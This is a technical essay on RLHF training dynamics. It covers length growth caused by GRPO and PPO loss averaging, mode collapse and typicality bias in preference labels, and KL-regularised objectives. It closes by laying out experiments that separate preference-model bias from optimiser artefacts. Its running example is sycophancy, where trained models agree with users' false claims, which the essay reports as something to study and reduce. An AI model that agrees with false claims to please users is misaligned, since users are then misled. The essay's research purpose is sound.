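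A length penalty would shorten answers whatever had lengthened them, so the success of the length term doesn't identify the cause. Park and colleagues found that DPO's implicit score hardly correlated with length on the training pairs, but length explained 30–46% of the score's variance on the policy's own answers. They conclude that the score goes wrong on answers unlike the training data.

However, some of that correlation comes from how the implicit score is calculated. The score sums log(π/π_base) over an answer's tokens. When the answers are sampled from π, each token's expected contribution is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so longer answers tend to score higher even if the policy has learned nothing about length. The overshoot is better evidence that the labels alone don't explain the growth.

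### When the loss depends on length

An optimiser can also treat long and short answers differently even when they receive the same score. GRPO's loss averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this division by length biases training.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem, two right and two wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. GRPO spreads each advantage over the answer's tokens:

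| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token with a fixed divisor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Under GRPO, each token in a wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty if the answer is ten times as long. The correct policy gradient gives every token the full advantage, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Using a fixed divisor does the same, up to a constant. GRPO's update is instead the policy gradient for a score equal to the advantage divided by the length. Under that score, a long wrong answer does better than a short one, although both receive a reward of 0.

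For right answers, the effect reverses and favours shorter ones. If the four answers start out equally likely and the policy can adjust each one separately, the first update makes wrong answers longer on average and right ones shorter, leaving the overall average length unchanged. The division therefore explains growth in wrong answers better than growth in answers generally. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly describes the bias as minor in GRPO, because positive and negative samples roughly balance, and more serious in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

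Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics, using a program that checked the final answer to assign the reward. Answers grew longer as reward rose under both GRPO and their corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Only GRPO's answers kept growing after the reward began to level off, and its wrong answers on the test problems were substantially longer than Dr. GRPO's. They saw a similar contrast in average length with a Llama model. But Dr. GRPO removes both the length term and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length term.

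The training used mathematics problems with checkable answers, without a preference model or a KL penalty. The fault could still affect RLHF, because Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every training sequence has the same length.

Later work disagrees about the remedy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's updates are noisier. Another common fix divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) objects that whichever side is longer, the correct or the incorrect answers, then dominates the update. The correct policy gradient also has this property, so the objection concerns how well the update works in practice, not whether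 it follows the objective.

Answers from a larger model also grew longer under group-wide division. Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025) report in *Sample More to Think Less* that answers from the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus grew from about 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 steps of GRPO, even though the reward penalised long correct answers. They suggest that weighting every token equally strengthens long correct answers as well as penalising long wrong ones, which reinforces the habits of a model already fine-tuned on long reasoning. Division by each answer's own length can't have caused this growth, because training used group-wide division instead.

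### Which observations distinguish the two explanations?

Answers growing longer under a score that ignores length would be the clearest sign of an optimiser artefact. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) came close to this test in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, running PPO on four mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved, so every answer received −0.5. Identical scores give no reason to change the policy, but the answers grew longer.

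One explanation combines how PPO spreads the final reward across an answer with how it averages the loss over tokens. The setting λ controls how far back the reward is spread. At the usual value of 0.95, the advantages add up to about 1/(1 − λ) = 20 times R, the final reward minus the value function's prediction, and fall mostly on the last few dozen tokens. Averaging over T tokens then gives a loss of about −20R/T. If the reward is 0.5 below the prediction (R = −0.5), the loss is 0.1 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.01 for one of 1,000. With λ = 1, the main term no longer depends on length.

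Fatemi and colleagues reject Liu and colleagues' account of GRPO because a longer answer adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. This is true of the loss's value, which is the same for both wrong answers in the table above, but training follows the gradient, and the weight on each token still differs tenfold between the two answers. The 1/T in Fatemi and colleagues' own PPO formula also comes from averaging over tokens, so the two accounts have more in common than they appear to.

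The paper's main graph shows the loss falling as answers get longer. This is weak evidence about why they got longer, because the formula predicts that pattern whatever the cause. The growth in length is more informative, though it came from only four problems. It also depends on errors in the value function, because a value function that correctly predicted −0.5 throughout would make every advantage zero.

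Training against other scores has left answers no longer, or made them shorter. Singhal and colleagues trained a preference model for harmlessness whose scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not lengthen answers. The pressure towards shorter answers could have hidden a smaller lengthening effect from PPO itself, but PPO clearly doesn't lengthen answers with every score. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shrank answers almost to nothing. When the researchers also rewarded the reasoning steps, without a length penalty, answers grew without limit.

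A second sign of the artefact is that only wrong answers get longer, since a preference for length should lengthen correct ones too. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, correct answers had grown from 211.6 to 212.0 tokens and wrong ones from 281 to 295. The test used only 100 school mathematics problems, so the result for wrong answers may rest on few examples.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were longer than correct ones at the end of training in a small Qwen model trained with GRPO's averaging. This gap alone does not show that training made wrong answers longer. Fatemi and colleagues found the same gap in models with and without reinforcement learning, perhaps because hard problems produce both long answers and mistakes. The average length of wrong answers can also grow during training because the model stops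 failing on easy problems, so the remaining wrong answers come from harder ones. Researchers can avoid this effect by tracking only problems that the model gets wrong both before and after training.

The third test changes the loss and keeps the score. If answers stop growing longer at the same reward, the loss was responsible. Dr. GRPO removed only part of the growth. Singhal and colleagues' balanced Stack data provide the reverse test, since the loss stayed the same and a new score removed the growth. They used TRL, one of the five libraries in which Liu and colleagues later found the division by length, so that division may have contributed to the growth on WebGPT and RLCD. Rerunning PPO on those datasets with the original preference models and a fixed divisor would measure its contribution.

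## Why do trained models give less varied answers?

Someone who asks a chatbot ten times for a joke about coffee may hear the same two or three jokes. Models that have only learned to continue text give more varied answers. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, after the mode, the most probable value in a distribution.

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an early forum post about the repetitive answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. The author then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train that model, but supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that labellers had given the top rating. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that the results did not reproduce in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. RLHF may still have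 contributed to text-davinci-002's repetitiveness, because the top-rated answers came from a mix of earlier models, some of which may have been trained with RLHF.

Training is meant to remove some variety. If half of the base policy's answers are wrong, training with a perfect reward model will remove them, and the remaining answers will be more alike. But a loss of variety among equally good answers, such as ten decent jokes about coffee, needs another explanation.

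### Do raters prefer typical answers?

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace mode collapse to the raters. People tend to like what is familiar and to find easily read statements more convincing, so raters may choose the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and measure how typical an answer is by its probability under a pretrained model.

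They tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, then calculated each answer's average log-probability per token. The more probable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The fitted weight on log-probability, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5.

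To see what such a preference does in training, suppose the preference model learns it exactly:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_base(y|x)

With this score, the exponential reweighting formula gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^(1 + αη) · e^(η·r_true(x, y))

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so among them optimisation raises each base probability to the power 1 + αη and rescales. Suppose the base policy produces three equally good jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a power of 3, these become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. If α = 0.57, a power of 3 requires an η of about 3.5.

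Best-of-N can reduce variety even more, because it depends only on how the samples rank. If the three jokes differ only in typicality, best-of-4 returns the most likely joke whenever it appears among the four samples, which happens 94% of the time, however small α is.

However, the power of 3 does not follow directly from the measured α, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If two equally correct 100-token answers differ by 0.1 in average log-probability, their totals differ by 10, so the base policy writes the likelier one about 22,000 times as often. Yet the fitted weight adds only 0.057 to its score. Per unit of total log-probability, α is then 0.0057, and the power at η = 3.5 is 1.02, assuming the fitted weight is in the preference model's units. Typicality bias of the measured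 size could therefore matter a lot for one-word answers, but for a 100-token paragraph, even an η of 100 would give a power of only about 1.57.

Answers matched on correctness can still differ in how well they are written, and a pretrained model will probably assign a lower probability to a clumsy or rambling answer than to a clear one. Part of α may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for good writing. The HelpSteer result is decent evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that this preference makes trained models repetitive.

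Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities, say five, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, by a measure based on the distance between their embeddings. The trained models could evidently still produce varied answers. But the prompt would work whatever had caused the narrowing, so its success isn't evidence that the raters caused it.

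### Can the objective distort answers when the score is perfect?

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the standard objective misrepresents people's preferences even if the preference model captures them exactly. In their running example, a user asks for a drink suggestion, and the possible answers are coffee and tea. Suppose 60% of raters prefer tea, but the base policy suggests coffee 90% of the time. At η = 1, the optimum weights each answer by its base probability times the share of raters who prefer it. The weights are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for coffee and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for tea, so the trained policy still suggests coffee 86% of the time.

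The result changes a great deal with η and with the base policy:

| η | Coffee, if the base policy suggests it 90% of the time | Coffee, if the base policy suggests it 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 86% | 40% |
| 5 | 54% | 12% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The trained policy reproduces the raters' 60–40 split at η = 1 only if the base policy was evenly divided. It stays close to the base policy when optimisation is weak, but strong optimisation makes it suggest the majority's choice almost every time, even though 40% of raters prefer coffee. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) emphasises the effect of strong optimisation and extends the point from opinions to variety in general, including the choice between equally suitable words.

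The 86% result is a distortion, but it doesn't show a loss of variety. Training moved the policy slightly towards the raters and made its suggestions a little more varied. The distortion comes from the base policy, and the objective fails to correct it. The loss of variety appears further down the table.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse: the base policy gives one answer almost no probability, so the trained policy almost never gives it either. They sampled pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that one answer in a pair was often vastly more probable than the other, whereas the preference model's outputs were much less lopsided. This is weaker evidence of collapse than it seems, because the probabilities are for exact wordings. A model can recommend tea quite often even if each of the thousand sentences it might use to do so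 is very improbable. Xiao and colleagues also suspect that differences in length explain much of the imbalance, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability.

Their remedy follows from splitting the KL penalty into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π_base) = H(π) + E_π[log π_base(y|x)]

The policy's entropy, H(π), rewards variety. The other term rewards answers with high probability under the base policy, much as a typicality-biased rater does. Xiao and colleagues keep the entropy term but drop the other one for all answers above a probability threshold. At η = 1, the optimal probabilities of those answers are then proportional to e^r, which gives the 60–40 split regardless of the base policy.

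In their experiments, this reduced the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the preference model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. It did not clearly make the answers more varied. For Llama-2-7B, the reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, but the average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, which makes the entropy figures hard to compare.

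*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* uses a method called SPL, which keeps both parts of the penalty but weights them separately. In tests reported in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026), SPL usually produced more varied answers than standard RLHF. But on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it gave the least varied answers of all the methods, and on two of the models its answers were worse than those of the model before training. The 2026 paper's own method, which seeks the highest entropy at a given level of quality, gave more varied answers than RLHF in every setting. Changing the objective can evidently recover some variety, though the theory alone doesn't guarantee it.

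### Should a model match the population?

These results are a bias only if a model ought to give each answer as often as people prefer it, and for many questions it shouldn't. If 60% of raters believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, nobody would want the model to give that answer 60% of the time. A model that assigns 80% probability to a claim should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time.

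Matching the split in users' preferences isn't obviously right for matters of taste either. Suppose 60% of users prefer tea and 40% prefer coffee. If each user gets one suggestion and the model knows nothing about them, always suggesting tea pleases 60% of users. Suggesting tea 60% of the time and coffee 40% of the time pleases only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). It would be better for the assistant to ask users which they prefer, or to offer both.

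The case for matching the raters is stronger when someone uses many answers together. A company that simulates a survey needs minority views to appear in the right proportion, and a writer who asks for 20 plots wants them to differ. I think the reply succeeds against the general claim that RLHF is biased whenever it fails to match the raters, but not against the narrower complaint that one objective cannot serve both people who want a single answer and people who use many together. A developer has to decide which answers should vary before calling the lack of variety a fault.

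### Is KL-regularised training designed to collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself can cause collapse, because the KL penalty in reinforcement learning also determines the target distribution. If that target has only one high peak, a policy that reaches it will lack variety whichever algorithm the developers use. Many researchers instead blame the direction of the KL divergence. They expect minimising the "reverse" form, KL(π ‖ target), to make a policy settle on one peak of the target, and minimising the "forward" form, KL(target ‖ π), to make it cover all of them.

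The ratio between the probabilities of any two answers determines how peaked the target is. Like the odds of agreement in the sycophancy examples, this ratio starts at its base value and grows exponentially with η times the difference in score. A 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* draws two consequences from this. First, small differences in score become huge differences in probability when β is small. With β = 0.001, an advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. Second, if two answers have the same score, as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem do, their ratio keeps its base value at every η, so weakening the penalty never makes a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one.

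"Designed to collapse" is therefore a fair description when scores differ slightly and β is small. It fits less well when scores are equal, because the objective then preserves the base policy's variety among good answers. If a common solution dominates after training, it already did before. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising the average score, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

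Researchers also use "mode collapse" in different senses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularisation "prevents mode collapse", meaning that every answer the base policy could give keeps a probability above zero. An answer with a probability of one in a billion still counts as preserved under this definition, although users would almost never see it. The two papers have the same formula and differ only in what they call "mode collapse".

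GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the scores so that the target covers all the good answers. For each good answer, they add a bonus that grows as its base probability falls. For two equally good answers to end up equally likely, the rarer one needs an advantage of

β · log(π_base(common) / π_base(rare))

This is the reverse of typicality bias, with α set to −β. The power 1 + αη becomes zero, so the three coffee jokes each get a third of the probability. The authors report more variety with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. But a bonus for rare answers, like the special prompt, would increase variety whatever had reduced it.

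### What does the optimiser add?

The rule for equal scores can reveal an optimiser artefact. If two answers always receive the same score and training changes the ratio between them, the algorithm must have caused the change.

Training can favour one correct answer over another even when both get the same reward. Suppose a problem has two correct answers, A and B, with base probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 goes to a wrong answer. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, a gradient step changes each number in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. A's number rises by 0.10 and B's by 0.06. A gains on B because the policy samples A more often and so reinforces it more often. Nothing restores the original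 ratio of 5 to 3 unless training includes a KL penalty, which would eventually do so.

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* proposes changing the advantage so that training can reinforce each action only by a finite amount. This would stop the policy from putting ever more probability on one answer, but training would no longer maximise the average score, so the change alters the objective as well as the algorithm.

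Variety can also fall where the reward gives no reason for any change. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted how many different answers a model gave to problems it had not yet answered correctly. After reinforcement learning, the model gave fewer different answers to these problems than the base policy did. Every answer so far had earned the same reward, so the ideal policy would have kept its original variety on these problems. The paper attributes the loss to the model concentrating on one answer to the problems it can solve, an effect that spreads to the other problems through the shared weights. If so, the loss is an optimiser artefact. The evidence comes from problems with checkable answers, not from RLHF on preferences.

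In the best-known comparison for RLHF itself, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-N and PPO, using the same preference model for the last two. They measured variety in words by the share of distinct word sequences, and variety in meaning by the distance between sentence embeddings and by how often answers contradict one another. They also distinguished variety among answers to one prompt from variety across prompts, which can be low even when a policy gives a different answer to every prompt, because it may phrase them all alike.

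In one study, PPO reduced both kinds of variety in summarisation, relative to supervised fine-tuning. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the same study found no meaningful difference in instruction following. PPO therefore doesn't reduce variety on every task.

The drop in variety on summarisation could come from the preference model's score, the algorithm or both, because going from supervised fine-tuning to PPO adds both a score and a method of optimising it. Comparing PPO with best-of-N is better, since best-of-N uses the same score without changing any weights. But Kirk and colleagues ran the methods at ordinary settings and did not match them on KL divergence. PPO typically moves much further from the base policy than best-of-N, so a difference in variety between them could come from stronger optimisation, the algorithm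 or both.

*Back to Basics* (2024) compared several methods on Anthropic's assistant dialogues, which gives a rough idea of how much the choice of algorithm affects variety. Four simpler reward-based methods had similar variety in single words, and variety in word pairs was slightly lower for the methods that reached higher scores. This looks more like an effect of optimisation strength than of the algorithm. However, the average answer had 16 tokens after PPO and 104 after DPO, and longer texts repeat more words, so their variety is hard to compare.

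### Which stage removes the variety?

In models with public copies from each stage of training, much of the loss comes before preference optimisation. Zhang and colleagues asked successive versions of Tülu 3 70B to continue poems. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the pretrained model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning removed more percentage points, but each stage removed about half of the remaining diversity. Typicality bias in the preference labels can't explain the first drop, because the model had not yet learned from those labels.

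Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested a model on a task where the correct amount of variety is known. They told the model which answers to give and how often, for example A 70% of the time and B 30%, then asked it 200 times. They scored the result by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and requested shares. This distance is 0 for a perfect match and 0.3 if the model in this example always answers A.

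For OLMo 2, the average distance rose from 0.236 in the pretrained model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO worsened it by about the same amount. Mistral 7B, whose developers describe its training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, went from 0.20 to 0.45, so a model can get much worse without RLHF. More training doesn't by itself increase the distance. Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining on code, scored 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the original and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

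The models could still describe the distributions they failed to follow. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the probabilities, the average distance from the target was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it answered one call at a time. The task measures how well a model randomises on request, which may have little to do with how varied its stories are, but in both this task and the poems, the loss of variety begins early.

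The amount of diversity lost at each training stage can also differ between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed a "Think" model, trained to reason at length, and an "Instruct" model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think model lost an average of 62% of the pretrained model's diversity across 15 tasks during supervised fine-tuning, leaving little for DPO to remove. The Instruct model had lost 38% by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and then lost more during DPO than the Think model did. On three mathematics and coding tasks, DPO made the Think model's answers slightly more varied. A comparison that began after supervised fine-tuning would have made preference training look nearly harmless for the Think model and damaging for the Instruct model.

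The paper attributes the Think model's early loss of variety to its fine-tuning examples, which came from only two teacher models and resembled one another. Skobelev and colleagues report results that fit this explanation. They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on human survey responses and on human solutions to programming problems. They then divided the chance that two of a model's answers to the same prompt match by the chance that two people's answers match. For programs, they used average similarity instead of exact matches. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do.

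On the surveys, three of the four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On the programs, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and a ratio below 1 means that a model's programs were more varied than people's. With enough human examples, fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily make answers less varied, because a model learns roughly as much variety as its examples contain, which is little if another chatbot wrote them.

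Language models overuse certain names for fictional characters, such as Elara and Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's recurring tales of Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. It also cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. These findings can both be right for the models tested, given how differently the Think and Instruct models behaved.

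### Crossing the labels with the optimisers

None of these studies changes the labels and the optimiser independently. An experiment could do this by starting from one base policy and training two preference models, one on the original labels and one on labels corrected for typicality. To correct the labels, researchers could take pairs of responses rated equal in quality and balance them for typicality, as Singhal and colleagues balanced theirs for length. They would then optimise the base policy against each preference model with best-of-N, PPO and a version of PPO whose penalty keeps only the entropy term.

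The three coffee jokes show what to expect if typicality is the only fault in the score. The table gives the share of the likeliest joke, which starts at 50%:

| Labels | Ideal solution at η = 3.5, with α = 0.57 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 94% |
| Corrected for typicality | 50% | 50% |

If PPO with the corrected labels produced that joke 65% of the time, the extra 15 percentage points would come from the optimiser. If PPO came close to the ideal solution in both rows, the labels would account for the loss of variety. If PPO works as intended, the entropy-only version with the corrected labels should produce each of the three jokes about a third of the time.

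Best-of-N might still reduce variety even with corrected labels. A preference model always gives the same joke the same score, so even random errors would make the same one of several equally good jokes win every time. Training several preference models on different samples of the labels would help distinguish random errors from typicality bias. With random errors, each model should give the highest score to a different joke, whereas typicality bias should make them all give it to the joke that the base policy already tells most often. Eisenstein and colleagues found that differently pretrained preference models usually chose different winners from the same 16 answers, which suggests that random errors could matter a good deal.

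The researchers would need to check that the correction had not made clumsy writing more attractive, since fluent text is also typical text. They would also need to repeat the experiment on more than one base policy. A policy fine-tuned on the output of two chatbots may have so little variety left that neither the labels nor the optimiser can make a visible difference. Both effects would have more room to appear in a policy fine-tuned on varied human answers.

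## How should the two sources be separated in a real training run?

The design for the coffee jokes, which crosses several scores with several optimisers, works for any habit that researchers can count. Suppose they want to know why a model agrees with users' false claims. They could take one base policy, write 1,000 questions that each contain a false claim, and optimise the policy against three scores:

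- The original preference model.
- A corrected preference model, trained from the same checkpoint on the same pairs of answers, but with labels from raters who had looked up the facts.
- The original model's scores, randomly shuffled among the answers to each prompt.

The corrected model removes rater bias. The researchers could also test for fitting error by training a third preference model on extra comparisons, labelled by the original raters, in which the user is wrong more often.

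### The runs and the evaluator

The two optimisers could be PPO and best-of-N. Training PPO on three scores, with four values of η and five random seeds for each, requires 60 runs. Best-of-N requires no training runs, because the researchers sample a few hundred answers per question from the base policy, score them with each preference model, and compute the result for every N. They can also use the same samples to estimate the ideal solution at modest values of η.

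If DPO replaces PPO, the researchers can pick the winner in each pair at random. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used this kind of sham run alongside DPO that favoured disagreeing with mistaken users. With random labels, DPO's average loss is lowest when training doesn't change the relative odds of the two answers, so a consistent shift across seeds would be an optimiser artefact.

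Five seeds per setting give only rough estimates. If the rate of agreement varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the difference between two scores at one η has a standard error of 2.5 points. Testing whether correcting the score helps more at a high η than at a low one requires comparing four sets of runs, which raises the standard error to 3.6 points. Each PPO run should also have its own preference model, trained with a different seed. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a quirk of one preference model for a property of the labels.

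The researchers can use an answer key to check whether the policy accepted a false claim. To measure overall quality, they need a judge with different pretraining from the preference models and trained on different comparisons, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that shared pretraining leads to shared errors. They should also track length, stated confidence and variety, and repeat at least part of the study on a second base policy.

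| Result | Likely source | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises with the original score under both optimisers, but not with the corrected or shuffled score | Preference-model bias | Whether it came from the raters or the fitting |
| It rises equally with all three scores under PPO, and with neither preference model under best-of-N | Optimiser artefact | Which part of the algorithm is responsible |
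| It rises with the original and corrected scores under both optimisers | Ambiguous | The correction may be incomplete, or the base policy's better answers may also agree more |
| It rises with the original score under PPO only, and shuffled scores have no effect | Ambiguous | PPO may have moved further, or an artefact may appear only when the score carries information |
| It is lower with the corrected score at the same β, but both scores give the same curve against KL divergence | Unchanged bias, weaker optimisation | Whether the correction did anything except shrink the scores |
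| It falls at low η and rises at high η | Rare agreeing answers with very high scores | Whether raters would also like those answers |
| It falls with the corrected score, but length or confidence rises | A shift from one bias to another | Whether quality improved overall |
| It is high in the base policy and hardly changes in any run | Base policy | Whether the score is biased too, since the rate has little room to rise |
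| Its direction differs between seeds | Random drift | Whether a small real effect lies underneath |

In the third row, researchers can compare the corrected model's reward gap on pairs that differ only in agreement with its gap on the policy's own answers. If only the second gap is positive, agreement is correlated with quality in the base policy's answers, as in the keyword experiment by Hahm and colleagues. In the fourth row, if the ideal solution predicts the rise at the same η, the score and the objective are enough to explain it. If it predicts no rise, the observed rise may be an artefact of PPO, or PPO may have found high-scoring answers too rare to appear among the samples.

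### Why an accurate preference model can train a policy slowly

In practice, replacing the preference model can change how fast the policy moves, although the study assumes that it leaves the optimisation unchanged. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, traced this to score variance, which is how much the scores differ among the answers the current policy is likely to give to a prompt. If those answers score about the same, their advantages are close to zero and training changes the policy slowly.

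"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that as the variance of the rewards given to the policy's answers shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as that variance to the power −1/3. The bound doesn't involve accuracy, which depends only on how a preference model ranks answers. A preference model could rank every answer correctly but give the likely ones nearly equal scores, and training against it could then take arbitrarily long. Another could rank almost everything wrongly but score one good answer far above the rest, and the policy would learn that answer quickly.

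In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and treated a larger preference model's score as the true score. They trained five preference models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They built a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their ranking, which made it perfectly accurate but gave it low variance. After one pass through the prompts, variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training score and at 0.83 with the rise in the true score. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28 with the rise in the true score.

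The negative correlation depends on the deliberately compressed model and doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in general. But the perfectly accurate model did train the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. For roughly the first two passes, even training on the true score worked less well than training on one of the learned preference models. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on the learned models, and sometimes fell.

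Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate preference model is always the best choice for it. The better of two preference models under best-of-N can therefore be the worse one under PPO, even though both optimisers work correctly. A researcher who sees less sycophancy with a corrected score under PPO, but not under best-of-N, should check the score variance before suspecting a fault in PPO.

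The best preference model also depends on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, A and B. One preference model gives A a high score and everything else the same low score, and a second does the same for B. A policy that often writes A but almost never B will improve quickly with the first preference model and hardly at all with the second. The result reverses for a policy that often writes B but almost never A. When Razin and colleagues trained several small policies against four public preference models, the preference model that produced the highest true score varied from policy to policy. The least accurate of the four on a standard benchmark had the highest score variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own score the most, but this advantage did not extend to the true score.

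Putting the scores on a common overall scale doesn't equalise their variance within prompts. Razin and colleagues did this, and the variance within prompts still ranged from 0.11 to 0.63. KL divergence at a small η is proportional to this variance, so at the same β it would be nearly six times as large with the highest-variance score as with the lowest. Dividing by the spread within each prompt, as GRPO does, equalises the scores more thoroughly but changes what they reward, because a trivial difference between ten equally good answers then counts as much as the difference between right and wrong answers on another prompt.

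### Does a good benchmark score carry over?

A developer might want to use a highly rated public preference model as the corrected score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well benchmark accuracy predicts results after optimisation. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the preference model must find the one correct answer among four. On seven other tests, each of 113 preference models picked the best of 16 answers from a Tülu 3 8B policy. The models' average results on those tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores.

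With PPO, by contrast, a low benchmark score roughly predicted a poor policy across 17 preference models, but all the suitable models with scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Policy performance dropped sharply when the preference model descended from a different post-trained model than the policy, even if both came from the same pretrained Llama model. It also dropped when the preference model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-rated preference models barely improved the policy.

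Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for each preference model over a range of settings. This helps find a good policy, but it hides differences in how quickly the policies improved and any decline after the peak. Their result also explains why the corrected preference model in the study above should share the original's starting checkpoint and prompts. If a developer replaces a biased preference model with an unbiased one trained from a different checkpoint and sycophancy falls, the policy may simply have learned less. This was less of a risk when Hahm and colleagues substituted four public preference models, because they used best-of-N.

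### Equal steps, equal KL divergence or equal score?

Researchers must also decide at which point in training to compare two runs. They can match the runs on training steps, KL divergence from the base policy or the score reached, and the choice can determine the result.

Take a base policy that agrees with false claims 20% of the time, and a preference model that scores agreeing answers 0.5 higher. The rest of its score measures quality, which is normally distributed with variance 1 and unrelated to agreement. A developer then produces a "corrected" preference model that, unknown to her, does nothing except halve every score. The ideal solutions give these rates of agreement:

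| Runs matched on | Original | "Corrected" | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same β (η = 2), same number of steps | 40% | 29% | The correction works |
| Same KL divergence (2.1 nats) | 40% | 40% | The correction has no effect |
| Same rise in the model's own score (2.1 points) | 40% | 65% | The correction backfires |

The second row is right, because halving the scores has the same effect as halving η. In the third row, the developer has to optimise four times as hard to gain the same number of points, because the scores are smaller.

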